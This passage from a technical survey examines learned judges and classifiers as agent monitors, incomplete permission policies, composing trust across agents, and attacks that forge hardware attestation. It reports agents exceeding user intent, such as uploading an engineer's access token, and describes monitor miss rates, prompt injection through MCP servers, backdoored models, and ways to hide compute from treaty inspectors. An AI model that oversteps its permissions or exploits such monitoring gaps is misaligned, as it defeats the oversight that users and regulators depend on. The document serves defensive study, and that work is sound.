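KNOX's regulation guard relies on a learned judge, so the trusted computing base again includes a learned component. For example, a user might ask the agent to send patients' laboratory results to a marketing firm. The planner lists the email and the executor proposes the same email, so the trajectory guard allows it. If the judge wrongly classifies the transfer as legal, the data is sent even though every other part worked correctly.

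A judge that approves everything can do only limited damage, because the monitor allows an action only if every applicable guard agrees. The judge still can't release the email to the stranger, because that email was never in the plan. A planner's mistake can do more damage. If the planner writes the wrong recipient into the plan, the trajectory guard will enforce the mistake, and the hardware will sign a correct record of the wrong policy. Duddu and colleagues assume that the planner and the executor are standard models from trusted public sources, which excludes a planner with a backdoor.

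The hardware can show which judge gave an answer and what information it received, but the evidence for the judge's accuracy comes from testing. The same judge missed none of the illegal transfers with two of the executors and 18.2% with the third, so a regulator can't assume its score with one agent will hold for another. The two perfect scores are each based on at most 75 illegal transfers. Even with all 75, the judge's true miss rate could be as high as 3.9%.

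Smaller judges have done worse. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 49 examples, using yes-or-no questions about privacy, security and other requirements. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert proposes using several specialised judges and sending cases to a person when the judges disagree. This would help with uncertain cases but not with mistakes the judges share.

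*EADC* (2026), a benchmark for legal compliance, also provides evidence in favour of model judges. A model's scores for 36 responses closely followed a legal expert's, with an average difference of 0.026. This supports using a model to grade a benchmark, where small errors average out. But a monitor decides on each transfer separately, and an attacker can look for the cases it gets wrong.

Companies already use such judges for decisions unrelated to law. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Auto Mode, the classifier that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, is the default on most of the company's subscription plans. Anthropic developed it after incidents in which agents went beyond what a user wanted, such as uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*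 (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions, and an outside test in which it missed as many as 81%. In that test, 36.8% of actions were of a kind that the classifier didn't review.

Human approval may be less reliable than a classifier. In Anthropic's own experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people who approved requests by hand caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. The classifier may still be too unreliable for a regulator to depend on.

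Letting code make the final decision reduces how much depends on the model. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) translates regulations into programs. In one of its examples, a language model approved a company's outsourcing because the company had published the details, but overlooked the regulation's timing conditions. A program that includes those conditions will always check them. In *ContextLens* (2026), a model answers narrow questions about a case, and fixed rules combine the answers into a verdict. Reviewers can read the rules, but the model's answers are still part of the trusted base.

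Neither approach supplies missing facts. For example, a transfer may be illegal because a patient withdrew consent yesterday, but the text of an email won't show that. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 300 risky cases in which the agent couldn't see the deciding fact. The agents broke the policy in 95.3% of cases when it wasn't in their instructions and in 40.7% when it was. A separate monitor with access to all the facts was more accurate but still missed some violations.

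### Incomplete policies in practice

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can only be as good as its profile. If a profile lets an agent read a project's folder and send its language model ten megabytes a day, a hijacked agent could send nine megabytes of confidential results to an attacker's account with the same model provider, and every signed bundle would correctly show that the agent complied with the profile. KNOX's manifest is narrower because it covers only one prompt, but it also has gaps. The tested version checks for compliance with only GDPR and HIPAA, so a transfer that breaks only a banking law would pass.

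A profile inferred by a language model may have gaps that are easy to overlook. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when a model wrote access rules directly, 60% of the rules that needed a condition on a record's owner lacked it, as did 44% of those that needed a condition on a record's status. In one kind of error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for any nurse. Such a rule is valid code, so a syntax check won't find the mistake. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review inferred profiles when the stakes are high. Without that review, the model that wrote the profile is part of the trusted base.

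Generated rules can also be too strict. *ActGov* (2026) had a model write policies for one set of tasks, then applied them to another. No attack succeeded, but only because the policies blocked most things they didn't cover.

A policy that omits a legitimate permission causes false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs in which a monitor raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had named the recipient in ordinary text, but the monitor accepted only recipients on a separate list. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. In one of these, an agent had permission to post on a website, but it was unclear whether this covered every page.

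People who write their own permission rules for an agent often choose to be asked later instead of deciding in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and a person approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

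## Does trust pass from one component to the next?

The evidence discussed so far covers a single model, filter or agent. Working systems combine many of these, often from different companies, and a relying party would like to check a few and extend its trust to the rest. The chain of trust in a booting computer, which can run from the firmware up to a weights file, seems to allow this.

Suppose the verifier trusts the firmware. It finds the bootloader's hash in the evidence and recognises it as that of a version that measures kernels correctly, so it can also trust the kernel's hash. By repeating this reasoning, the verifier can identify every component up to the weights, provided that each component that measures another is sound.

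The verifier learns very little about how components behave when trust passes from one to the next. It relies on only one fact about the bootloader's behaviour, that the bootloader measures the kernel before starting it. A reviewer can establish that fact by reading a short routine, but it isn't evidence that the kernel behaves well. If a language model is at the end of the chain, the verifier knows its hash but not how it will behave. A language model in the middle would break the chain, because no reviewer could confirm that it measures every component it starts.

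Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, call an attestation scheme transitive if a valid proof for a system implies a valid proof for the smaller system it extends. For example, valid evidence for the hardware, libraries and weights together implies valid evidence for the hardware and libraries alone. This rule applies to the integrity of components. No similar rule holds for their behavior, because components that behave well separately may behave badly together.

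### Two correct agents and an overdrawn account

Agent A pays a company's suppliers and comes with a guarantee that no single transfer exceeds $1,000. Agent B manages the company's cash. Each morning it leaves $1,000 in the account and invests the rest, assuming the day's transfers will total less than $1,000. One day, A makes three transfers of $600. Each is within A's guarantee, but together they come to $1,800 and overdraw the account by $800.

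Both agents ran the approved software and weights, so a verifier would have accepted the evidence from both. Behavioural attestation would have found nothing wrong either, because A kept to its policy. The fault lies in the fit between A's guarantee and B's assumption. If t1 to tn are the day's transfers, these are

A's guarantee, G: every t_i ≤ 1,000

B's assumption, H: t1 + t2 + … + tn < 1,000

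Trust in A supports trust in B's result only if every sequence of transfers that satisfies G also satisfies H. The sequence 600, 600, 600 satisfies G but not H, so this condition fails. Attestation can show which versions of A and B are running, and an audit, a proof or a reference monitor can show that A meets G, but someone still has to check whether G implies H.

The company could limit A to three transfers a day of at most $300 each. The daily total is then at most $900, so the new guarantee implies H. These limits also block a harmless single payment of $500, which a module that keeps a running total would allow. But if the company adds a second paying agent with the same limits, the two can together send $1,800 a day while each keeps its own guarantee. The check therefore has to cover every agent that draws on the account, and someone has to repeat it whenever the company adds one.

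A component's assumptions and guarantees together form its contract. A program can compare two contracts if both consist of simple arithmetic, as here, but not if A guarantees that its summaries are accurate and B assumes that they leave out nothing important.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose agent A promises to keep to its limit as long as agent B reports the balance correctly, and B promises to report the balance correctly as long as A keeps to its limit. If both agents fail from the first day, neither has broken its contract, because each promise applies only while the other agent works. The company needs a starting point outside the circle, such as a balance confirmed by the bank.

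Sellers may also exaggerate what their agents can do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that an outside attester, acting as a notary, run a public benchmark with a stated random seed and sign a transcript that others can reproduce. The paper concedes that an attester may collude with a seller, that a subtle bias in the choice of tests won't show up in a public log, and that some capabilities are too expensive to test again. A good transcript would support the claim that A meets G, but the buyer would still have to compare G with H.

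### From the processor to an outside tool

If a company rents a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, serves a model on it, and runs an agent that looks up exchange rates through an outside service, each connection between these components needs its own evidence.

| Joint | Evidence that binds the two sides | What the verifier loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU | A hash of the GPU's report inside the processor's report, and an encrypted channel | Assurance that the host can't read or change what is in GPU memory |
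| Virtual machine and serving software | Measurements of each program as it loads, anchored in the processor's report | Knowledge of anything loaded after the initial image |
| Serving software and weights | A digest that the measured software computes from the file it uses | Knowledge of which model is running |
| Model and agent | A signed statement that covers the model's digest, the request and the answer | Knowledge of which model answered the agent |
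| Agent and outside tool | The tool's own attestation, tied to the connection | Knowledge of which code produced the reply |

NVIDIA gives each GPU a secret key at manufacture. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU derives its attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked, and reads a report that identifies the firmware and driver. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier then fetches the matching reference values from another NVIDIA service. NVIDIA therefore supplies the GPU's identity, the reference values and the revocation status.

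Valid reports from a processor and a GPU don't show that the two work together. A dishonest host could combine its own virtual machine's report with one from a GPU in another building. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) puts a hash of the GPU's report into the supplied-data field of the processor's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) does the same. The hash shows that software in the virtual machine held the GPU's report. The verifier must also know that this software opened an encrypted channel to that GPU and sends data to no other GPU.

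If the GPU can't attest, the processor can still check its results. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, describes Slalom, a system in which an untrusted GPU multiplies large matrices and a TEE verifies the results. A well-known way to check a product C = AB is to pick a random vector r and compare Cr with A(Br). A wrong product is very unlikely to pass when r is drawn from a large range. For 4,000 × 4,000 matrices, the check takes about 48 million multiplications, compared with 64 billion for computing the product by the ordinary method.

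This check protects the result but not the secrecy of the data. Schemes that hide data from an unattested GPU can be fragile. Forough and colleagues cite an attack that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. It targeted schemes that save time by reusing precomputed secrets.

An agent often calls a model run by another company that offers no attestation evidence. An attested router can protect the traffic between them, but it doesn't verify the provider itself. Xie and colleagues tested four attacks by a malicious router operator: rewriting commands, swapping software packages for malicious look-alikes, waiting for a trigger before acting, and stealing passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on their attested one, which added about six milliseconds per request. Earlier attested gateways let users check the evidence only after sending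 their messages, which was too late to keep the contents secret.

The provider needs no new hardware or software, which makes the router easy to adopt. It also means the evidence covers nothing beyond the router, so the user can't tell which model produced the answer. The router's operator also still chooses which provider account handles each request.

Evidence is usually weakest for outside tools. Many agents connect to these tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Forough and colleagues report an analysis which found that an MCP server can claim any permissions, and that the model receives text from all connected servers without a reliable record of which server sent what. Across 847 attack scenarios, prompt injection succeeded 23% to 41% more often than in equivalent systems without MCP. The AttestMCP extension authenticates messages and requires attestation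 of the permissions a server claims, but an authentic message from the exchange-rate service can still contain a wrong rate.

Processor makers also use different evidence formats. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets Intel and AMD TEEs verify each other without shared infrastructure. They add that when an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the two companies' audit records have to match. Otherwise, an investigator may find a valid record on each side but have no way to connect them.

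### Measuring from the bottom up

Layered attestation uses evidence from several layers of a system, and that evidence depends on the order in which the system measures them. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) gives the example of a company that admits a laptop to its network only after a virus scan. One trusted program measures the virus checker, another measures the kernel, and the virus checker scans everything else.

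If the scan runs before the virus checker is measured, an attacker who took over the virus checker months ago can make it report a clean scan, then restore the original program before the measurement. If the measurement comes first, the attacker has to either take over the virus checker in the short interval between its measurement and the scan, or corrupt something deeper, such as the program that measures the virus checker.

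Rowe proves a general version of this, the "recent or deep" theorem. Define the dependencies of a component o as

D(o) = the components that measure o, and whatever those components need in order to run correctly

Measuring one component can depend on others, as a file scan depends on the virus checker and the kernel. If the system measures deeper components before shallower ones, an attacker can corrupt a component without detection only by recently corrupting one of its dependencies or by corrupting something deeper still. On a model server, this order is the kernel first, then the program that hashes the weights, then the weights.

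The verifier also needs evidence of the order in which components were measured. Rowe points out that a TPM quote may not show this order, especially if a corrupted component can add values to the registers, and proves that one way of recording the values preserves the guarantee under certain assumptions. Sun and Evans instead want a proof that is the same whatever order the components are processed in. That makes hashes easy to combine, but the verifier then has to learn the order of measurement from another source.

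Copland is a language for specifying layered attestations exactly. Petz and Alexander (2020), in *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols*, also use a virus checker as their example. In slightly simplified notation, one request is

@p {n} [ @m {n} [ hash(v) → sign ] → scan(t) → sign ]

The symbol @p sends the request in brackets to machine p, and n is a nonce. Each arrow means that the step on its left must finish before the next one starts. Machine p first sends a request to m, an isolated measuring environment, to hash the virus checker and operating system, v, and sign the result. Then p scans the applications, t, and signs all the evidence together. If the virus checker gets its updates from another server, q, the full request can begin with a similar request to q. An agent's host could use the same form to collect evidence from the model's host before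 reporting its own.

Petz and Alexander wrote a compiler for Copland and proved that the compiled program follows the specified order. The proof assumes that any other machines receiving requests also execute Copland correctly. They describe trust as relative because a longer request gives the verifier more evidence, and the verifier must decide how much is enough.

### Composite evidence for agents

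Composite evidence combines the hardware's evidence with a record of what an agent did. Sokolov proposes that the verifier give two verdicts, since neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The verifier judges the action authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform attested, contested or expired. "Contested" means that the measurements differ from the reference values. An authorised action on a contested platform deserves particular attention, because the agent's record looks clean while the hardware evidence shows that something has changed. Agent A's third transfer would be authorised and its platform attested, so this scheme would not flag the overdraft.

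Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, covers more of the agent. Its core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. A small monitor has the highest privilege and the agents have the lowest, with no direct access to the network. An agent's behaviour may depend on one company's model, another's adapter and a third's tools, so Omega combines the digests of these parts into a single attested identity. It does this through what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation:

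1. At start-up, the processor measures the monitor, and each later part of the platform is measured as it loads. The platform verifies the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it.
2. The user sends a nonce. The processor signs a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key, which the user then uses to set up an encrypted connection.
3. When an application first runs, Omega hashes its code, model, adapters and policy, and keeps the results.
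4. For each request, Omega hashes only the input, the user's policy and the answer, and reports these with the stored hashes.

Reusing the stored hashes would cut the time needed to attest ten requests from about 257 seconds to about 27.5 seconds. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, and these steps would run only once. Attesting an input and answer, which must be done for every request, took about 0.2 seconds. However, like start-up evidence, reused hashes may miss changes made after they were recorded.

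Bodea and colleagues used the protocol checker Tamarin to prove that an accepted answer came from a genuine Omega system running the requested application, model and policy. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's attestation works. The design also assumes that a component, once validated, behaves according to its measurement. This assumption is reasonable for a short, audited program but not for a model. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as a defence against backdoored models. It can stop a host from substituting a backdoored model, but it doesn't protect a user whose chosen model already has a backdoor.

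Omega limits that damage by checking every tool call and every message between agents against a policy. In tests of five kinds of attack, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them, although blocking one kind depends on the user refusing a request for confirmation. The strongest model made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks without an attack, 71.2% under attack without the policies, and 81% under attack with them. The policies therefore prevented the harmful actions but not all the disruption. The researchers wrote a policy for each kind of attack, and the prototype ran without trusted boot or the hardware privilege levels, so these tests provide little evidence about the full design.

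### Trust along a chain of agents

Some systems express trust as a number that shrinks with distance. In *NostrAgent* (2026), agents sign statements of how confident they are that another agent has some capability. For a path of k statements with confidences w1 to wk, the score is

s = 0.5^k × w1 × w2 × … × wk

By default, paths longer than four steps don't count. With a confidence of 0.9 at every step, the score is 0.45 after one step, 0.20 after two, 0.09 after three and 0.04 after four. Several paths to the same agent combine as

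trust = 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)…(1 − sm)

This scoring method treats the paths as independent evidence, so ten separate two-step paths raise the score from 0.20 to 0.90. If all ten attesters relied on the same benchmark result, the higher score reflects no new information. The factor of 0.5 is also a default setting, not a measured error rate.

Distance is a poor substitute for a contract. Even if Agent B were certain that A never sends more than $1,000 at once, the account would still be overdrawn. Contracts that fit together let us bound the combined failure rate. If six components each break their contracts in at most 1% of runs, then at least 94% of runs have no broken contract, even if the failures are related. As with test scores, this bound doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

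Trust can also weaken from one copy of a model to the next. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, use "copy" broadly, to include the same algorithm trained on new data and a different algorithm trained on the old data. Their example is a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model with a local branch's records. They define four degrees of trust in a copy (justifiably, equally, weakly and almost trustworthy), based on how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how closely. They then study copies of copies.

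Unlike exact copies, copies that are each close to their predecessor can drift far from the original. Suppose a bank accepts a copy if its estimate for an applicant is within 0.03 of its predecessor's, and grants a loan if the estimate is at least 0.55. The original gives one applicant 0.60, the first copy gives 0.57 and the second gives 0.54. Each copy passes the bank's test, but the second refuses a loan that the original would have granted. After n copies, the estimate may have moved by up to 0.03n. Comparing every copy with the original would keep the difference within 0.03, but a copy could still change a decision near the threshold. Ceragioli and Primiero also cite earlier work on inexact copies of programs, in which a copy may fail to satisfy a safety property that the original satisfies.

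### Explicit contracts and fresh checks

Nobody can audit every component before every use, which is the main argument for letting some trust pass from one component to the next. If an agent has a clear contract and someone has checked it against its neighbours' contracts, many customers can rely on that work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar position on permissions, that passing authority between agents is not unsafe in itself but every step should narrow it. For example, an agent asked to summarise a document shouldn't inherit permission to change it. The paper describes this approach as an intuition behind a few early designs, not a settled consensus. Current practice falls well short of it, because agents that pass on instructions and credentials rarely verify each other cryptographically, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and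 Krawiecka, 2026).

Even when each delegation narrows authority, sub-agents can together exceed their parent's limit. If agent A may send up to $1,000 at a time and delegates to three sub-agents with limits of $600 each, they can send $1,800 between them. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which one agent creates too many sub-agents. A signed limit sets how many are allowed, and the verifier keeps a count for each parent. The verifier can detect forged or shortened delegation chains from the signed records alone, but it needs the count to enforce the limit.

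One reason to check every interaction afresh is that a contract may be wrong or out of date. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may fully control any agent's model. Trusted programs outside the agents limit what each agent may do, and the operator can quickly withdraw a compromised agent's authority. A prompt injection that takes over one agent then gives the attacker only that agent's permissions, however much neighbouring agents trusted it.

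Such checks add little delay when an ordinary program can make them. Omega took about 40 milliseconds to check a tool call against its policy, while the model took about 1.67 seconds to produce the request. But a program that checks each message separately would approve all three $600 transfers. It needs a running total across every agent using the account, just as AEGIS needs a central verifier to connect the actions of several agents.

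The best place to prevent the overdraft is the account itself, where a small module could refuse any transfer that would bring the day's total to $1,000 or more. B's assumption would then hold whatever A did, and the company could replace A or add other paying agents without comparing contracts again. This works because a program can check the assumption by adding up the day's transfers. If B instead relies on A to summarise a supplier's contract correctly, no short program can check the summary, and B's operator has to depend on A's test results or have a person read the contract.

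Fresh checks still leave some transitive trust. The module at the account has to identify which agent sent a request, and *Delegation Without Trust* acknowledges that tying a credential to one agent's software is only as secure as the attestation that identifies that software.

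## How far can the hardware root be trusted?

Signed test scores, proofs that a filter ran, and records of an agent's actions all rely on a key inside a chip and a certificate from the chip's maker. A relying party that accepts this evidence makes five assumptions about the hardware and the people behind it.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false | What the relying party can check |
|---|---|---|
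| The chip's design is sound | The hardware leaks protected memory or signs a false measurement | Published research and the maker's security bulletins |
| The signing key never left the chip | Anyone with a copy of the key can sign any measurement | Nothing in the signature itself |
| The firmware is current | An attacker uses a flaw that the maker has already fixed | Version numbers in the signed report |
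| The maker is honest | The maker certifies a key that isn't in a real chip | Very little beyond audits and reputation |
| The verifier is independent | The verifier passes a machine that should fail | The relying party can run its own verifier |

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the origin of the keys the hardest part to accept. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys in their own chips, and anyone who can certify a key can produce valid evidence for any software without owning a chip. Outsiders also can't easily check a chip's design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip without adding any gates or changing its layout, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it.

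Independent verification can also be hard to get. Microsoft runs a service that verifies machines in its Azure cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, calls this service a proprietary black box. A customer who uses it depends on Microsoft both to provide the machine and to verify it.

### Signatures from an extracted key

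A verifier checks a signature by computing

Verify(public key, message, signature)

The result of a signature check depends only on the message, the signature and the public key. If a chip signs a message, and a laptop signs the same message with a copy of the chip's private key, both signatures pass. The maker's certificate doesn't help tell them apart, because it shows that the maker approved the key for a genuine chip, which remains true after someone has copied the key.

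Suppose an attacker with an extracted key wants the hospital's patient records. The hospital sends a fresh nonce. On any computer, even one without a TEE, the attacker writes a report that contains the nonce, the approved hashes and a hash of the attacker's own public key, and signs it with the extracted key. Every check passes, so the hospital encrypts the records with the attacker's public key.

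The maker can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but it may never find out if the thief uses the key quietly. Until the key is revoked, the thief can use it to sign reports for any number of unprotected machines.

### Physical attacks published in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all of which require physical access to the server. WireTap's equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM's cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to servers with DDR5, a newer generation of memory. Their equipment also cost less than $1,000, and they write that hobbyists could carry out the attack.

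| Attack | Products affected | What attackers could forge or expose | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | An SGX attestation key, and with it forged SGX evidence | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory, including SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, but an optional mode on newer processors gives more protection |
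| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Intel attestation keys, forged SGX and TDX evidence, and signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

According to the Ritual engineer's post, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. Its developers forged TDX evidence with nonsensical measurements, and the evidence still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

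The attack also affects GPUs, although nobody extracted a GPU's key. Chuang and colleagues presented attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine, then ran the work without any protection. The processor's report normally includes a hash of the GPU's report to tie the two together, but an attacker who can forge the processor's report can put any hash in it. PAL\*M, KNOX and the Trusted Model Environment all use Intel TDX with an NVIDIA GPU, so a vendor who tests a model on its own server could use an extracted key to sign any score it liked.

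Intel said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It advised relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel kept the same position for DDR5 servers in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin about a physical attack that several of the Battering RAM researchers had reported.

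Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, so they expect attacks on it to stay practical for the foreseeable future.

### Later attacks and fixes

Some attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests. AMD's threat model covers malicious hosts, and the company released firmware updates for three generations of processors.

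The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026. During those eight months, a verifier that followed public bulletins had no reason to reject the affected machines. After the fix, a verifier has to reject reports from older firmware immediately, even if the measurements of the customer's software still match.

*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same part of AMD's processors. It too lets a malicious host change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and *SKYFALL*, an attack that exposes data from AMD confidential virtual machines. AMD has assigned SKYFALL a CVE number.

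*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack that affects Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install a device whose parts cost $159, and can do the rest remotely. On TDX, the attacker can get a valid report for their own virtual machine with the measurement of a legitimate one, even in Intel's stronger integrity mode. The key never leaves the chip. A genuine processor signs the false measurement, so replacing or revoking keys would not solve the problem.

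Intel and AMD consider the DDRop attack outside their threat models, and a simple software patch isn't feasible, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP than on Intel's TDX.

A chip maker can fix a flaw even if it calls the flaw out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers an attack that requires physical access and could let the attacker run their own code on the processor that manages AMD's protections. AMD released updates for its server processors as an extra layer of defence, months before publishing the bulletin.

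### A customer checking a cloud provider

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a machine from a large cloud provider. The Ritual engineer's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre, so an outsider would struggle to get 15 minutes alone with a server. The hospital still has to trust the provider's staff. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as possible routes to the hardware.

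The hospital first needs to know that its machine is in such a building, and ordinary attestation doesn't show this. The same post compares three providers:

- **Google** publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server at home and get evidence that looks the same as Google's.
- **Microsoft** adds a certificate showing that the machine is in Azure. But on TDX, the hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer depends on that layer for measurements of its own operating system.
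- **Amazon** signs the evidence for its Nitro enclaves itself. This shows who runs the machine and is simple to check, but all the trust rests on Amazon.

Intel has published a format in which an operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not shipped when the post appeared. With such a statement, the hospital could reject a key extracted from a server in someone's basement. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors for the same reason.

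Attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use, checks which software is running but not which server the client has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

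### A regulator or rival state checking the owner

A regulator who checks an AI developer's own servers can't rely on the developer's guards to prevent tampering. The developer has unlimited access to the hardware, may have a reason to cheat, and can easily afford a $159 attack. Intel and AMD exclude attackers with this kind of physical access from their threat models. Attestation can still reveal mistakes, and a dishonest developer would have to tamper deliberately to defeat it, which employees might notice and report. But the regulator shouldn't assume that the signature is secure against the developer.

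For a test score, the regulator can address this by requiring the developer to run the test in the data centre of a cloud provider with no stake in the result. This is harder to arrange for an agent that runs every day on the developer's own cluster.

A rival state can also pressure chip makers or tamper with deliveries. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably can't depend only on makers in one country.

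A treaty inspector also needs to know what the rest of the hardware is doing. Genuine evidence from one virtual machine shows nothing about a second one that the owner starts beside it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of the capacity. Those 100 GPUs' worth of work would reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in

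10^24 / (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. Every attestation that the inspector received could be genuine.

### Protecting a model from its customer

The owner of the machine is also the party to guard against when an AI company sends its weights to a customer's own servers. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the process:

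1. The model's builder encrypts the weights and signs the conditions for using them.
2. A protected program on the customer's server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
3. The processor, and the GPU if the conditions require it, produces evidence tied to the challenge, the program's measurement and a key for receiving the secret.
4. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If everything matches, it releases the decryption key to that program only.

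The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

The public test suite checks much less than this. Its 91 tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a builder still has to test the actual hardware.

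OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature can't show whether the key behind it has been extracted, and refers users to the research on physical attacks. The problem is serious for this standard because the customer may keep the server in its own building. If the customer forges the evidence once and copies the decrypted weights, withdrawing access afterwards has no effect. Builders of valuable models would be safer releasing weights only to servers in an independent data centre, although some customers want the standard because they insist on infrastructure they control.

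### The cost of hardware attestation

Speed is now a minor obstacle for a model that fits on one server. NVIDIA ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on an eight-GPU server, the HGX B300, with the server's protections on and off. Across tests with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, turning the protections on reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% for inputs of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0% to 3.6% for inputs of 8,192 tokens.

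These are the maker's own figures for one model on one type of server, running software that NVIDIA helped optimise. They apply to steady use, so they don't show how long a server takes to start. NVIDIA's protected connection covers up to eight GPUs, so a model spread over more of them needs further links between protected machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and re-execution

As with test scores, a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z estimates that producing such proofs slows a model's answers by several orders of magnitude. At a 1,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours, which rules out proving every answer from a large model.

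In re-execution, the verifier runs the same model on the same input on its own hardware and compares the answers. This works for any model that the verifier's hardware can run, and takes about as much computation as producing the original answer. The verifier needs the weights and the input, which the operator may want to keep secret. Rounding can also make two machines produce different answers even when both run the model correctly. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of the arithmetic and using 32-bit numbers.

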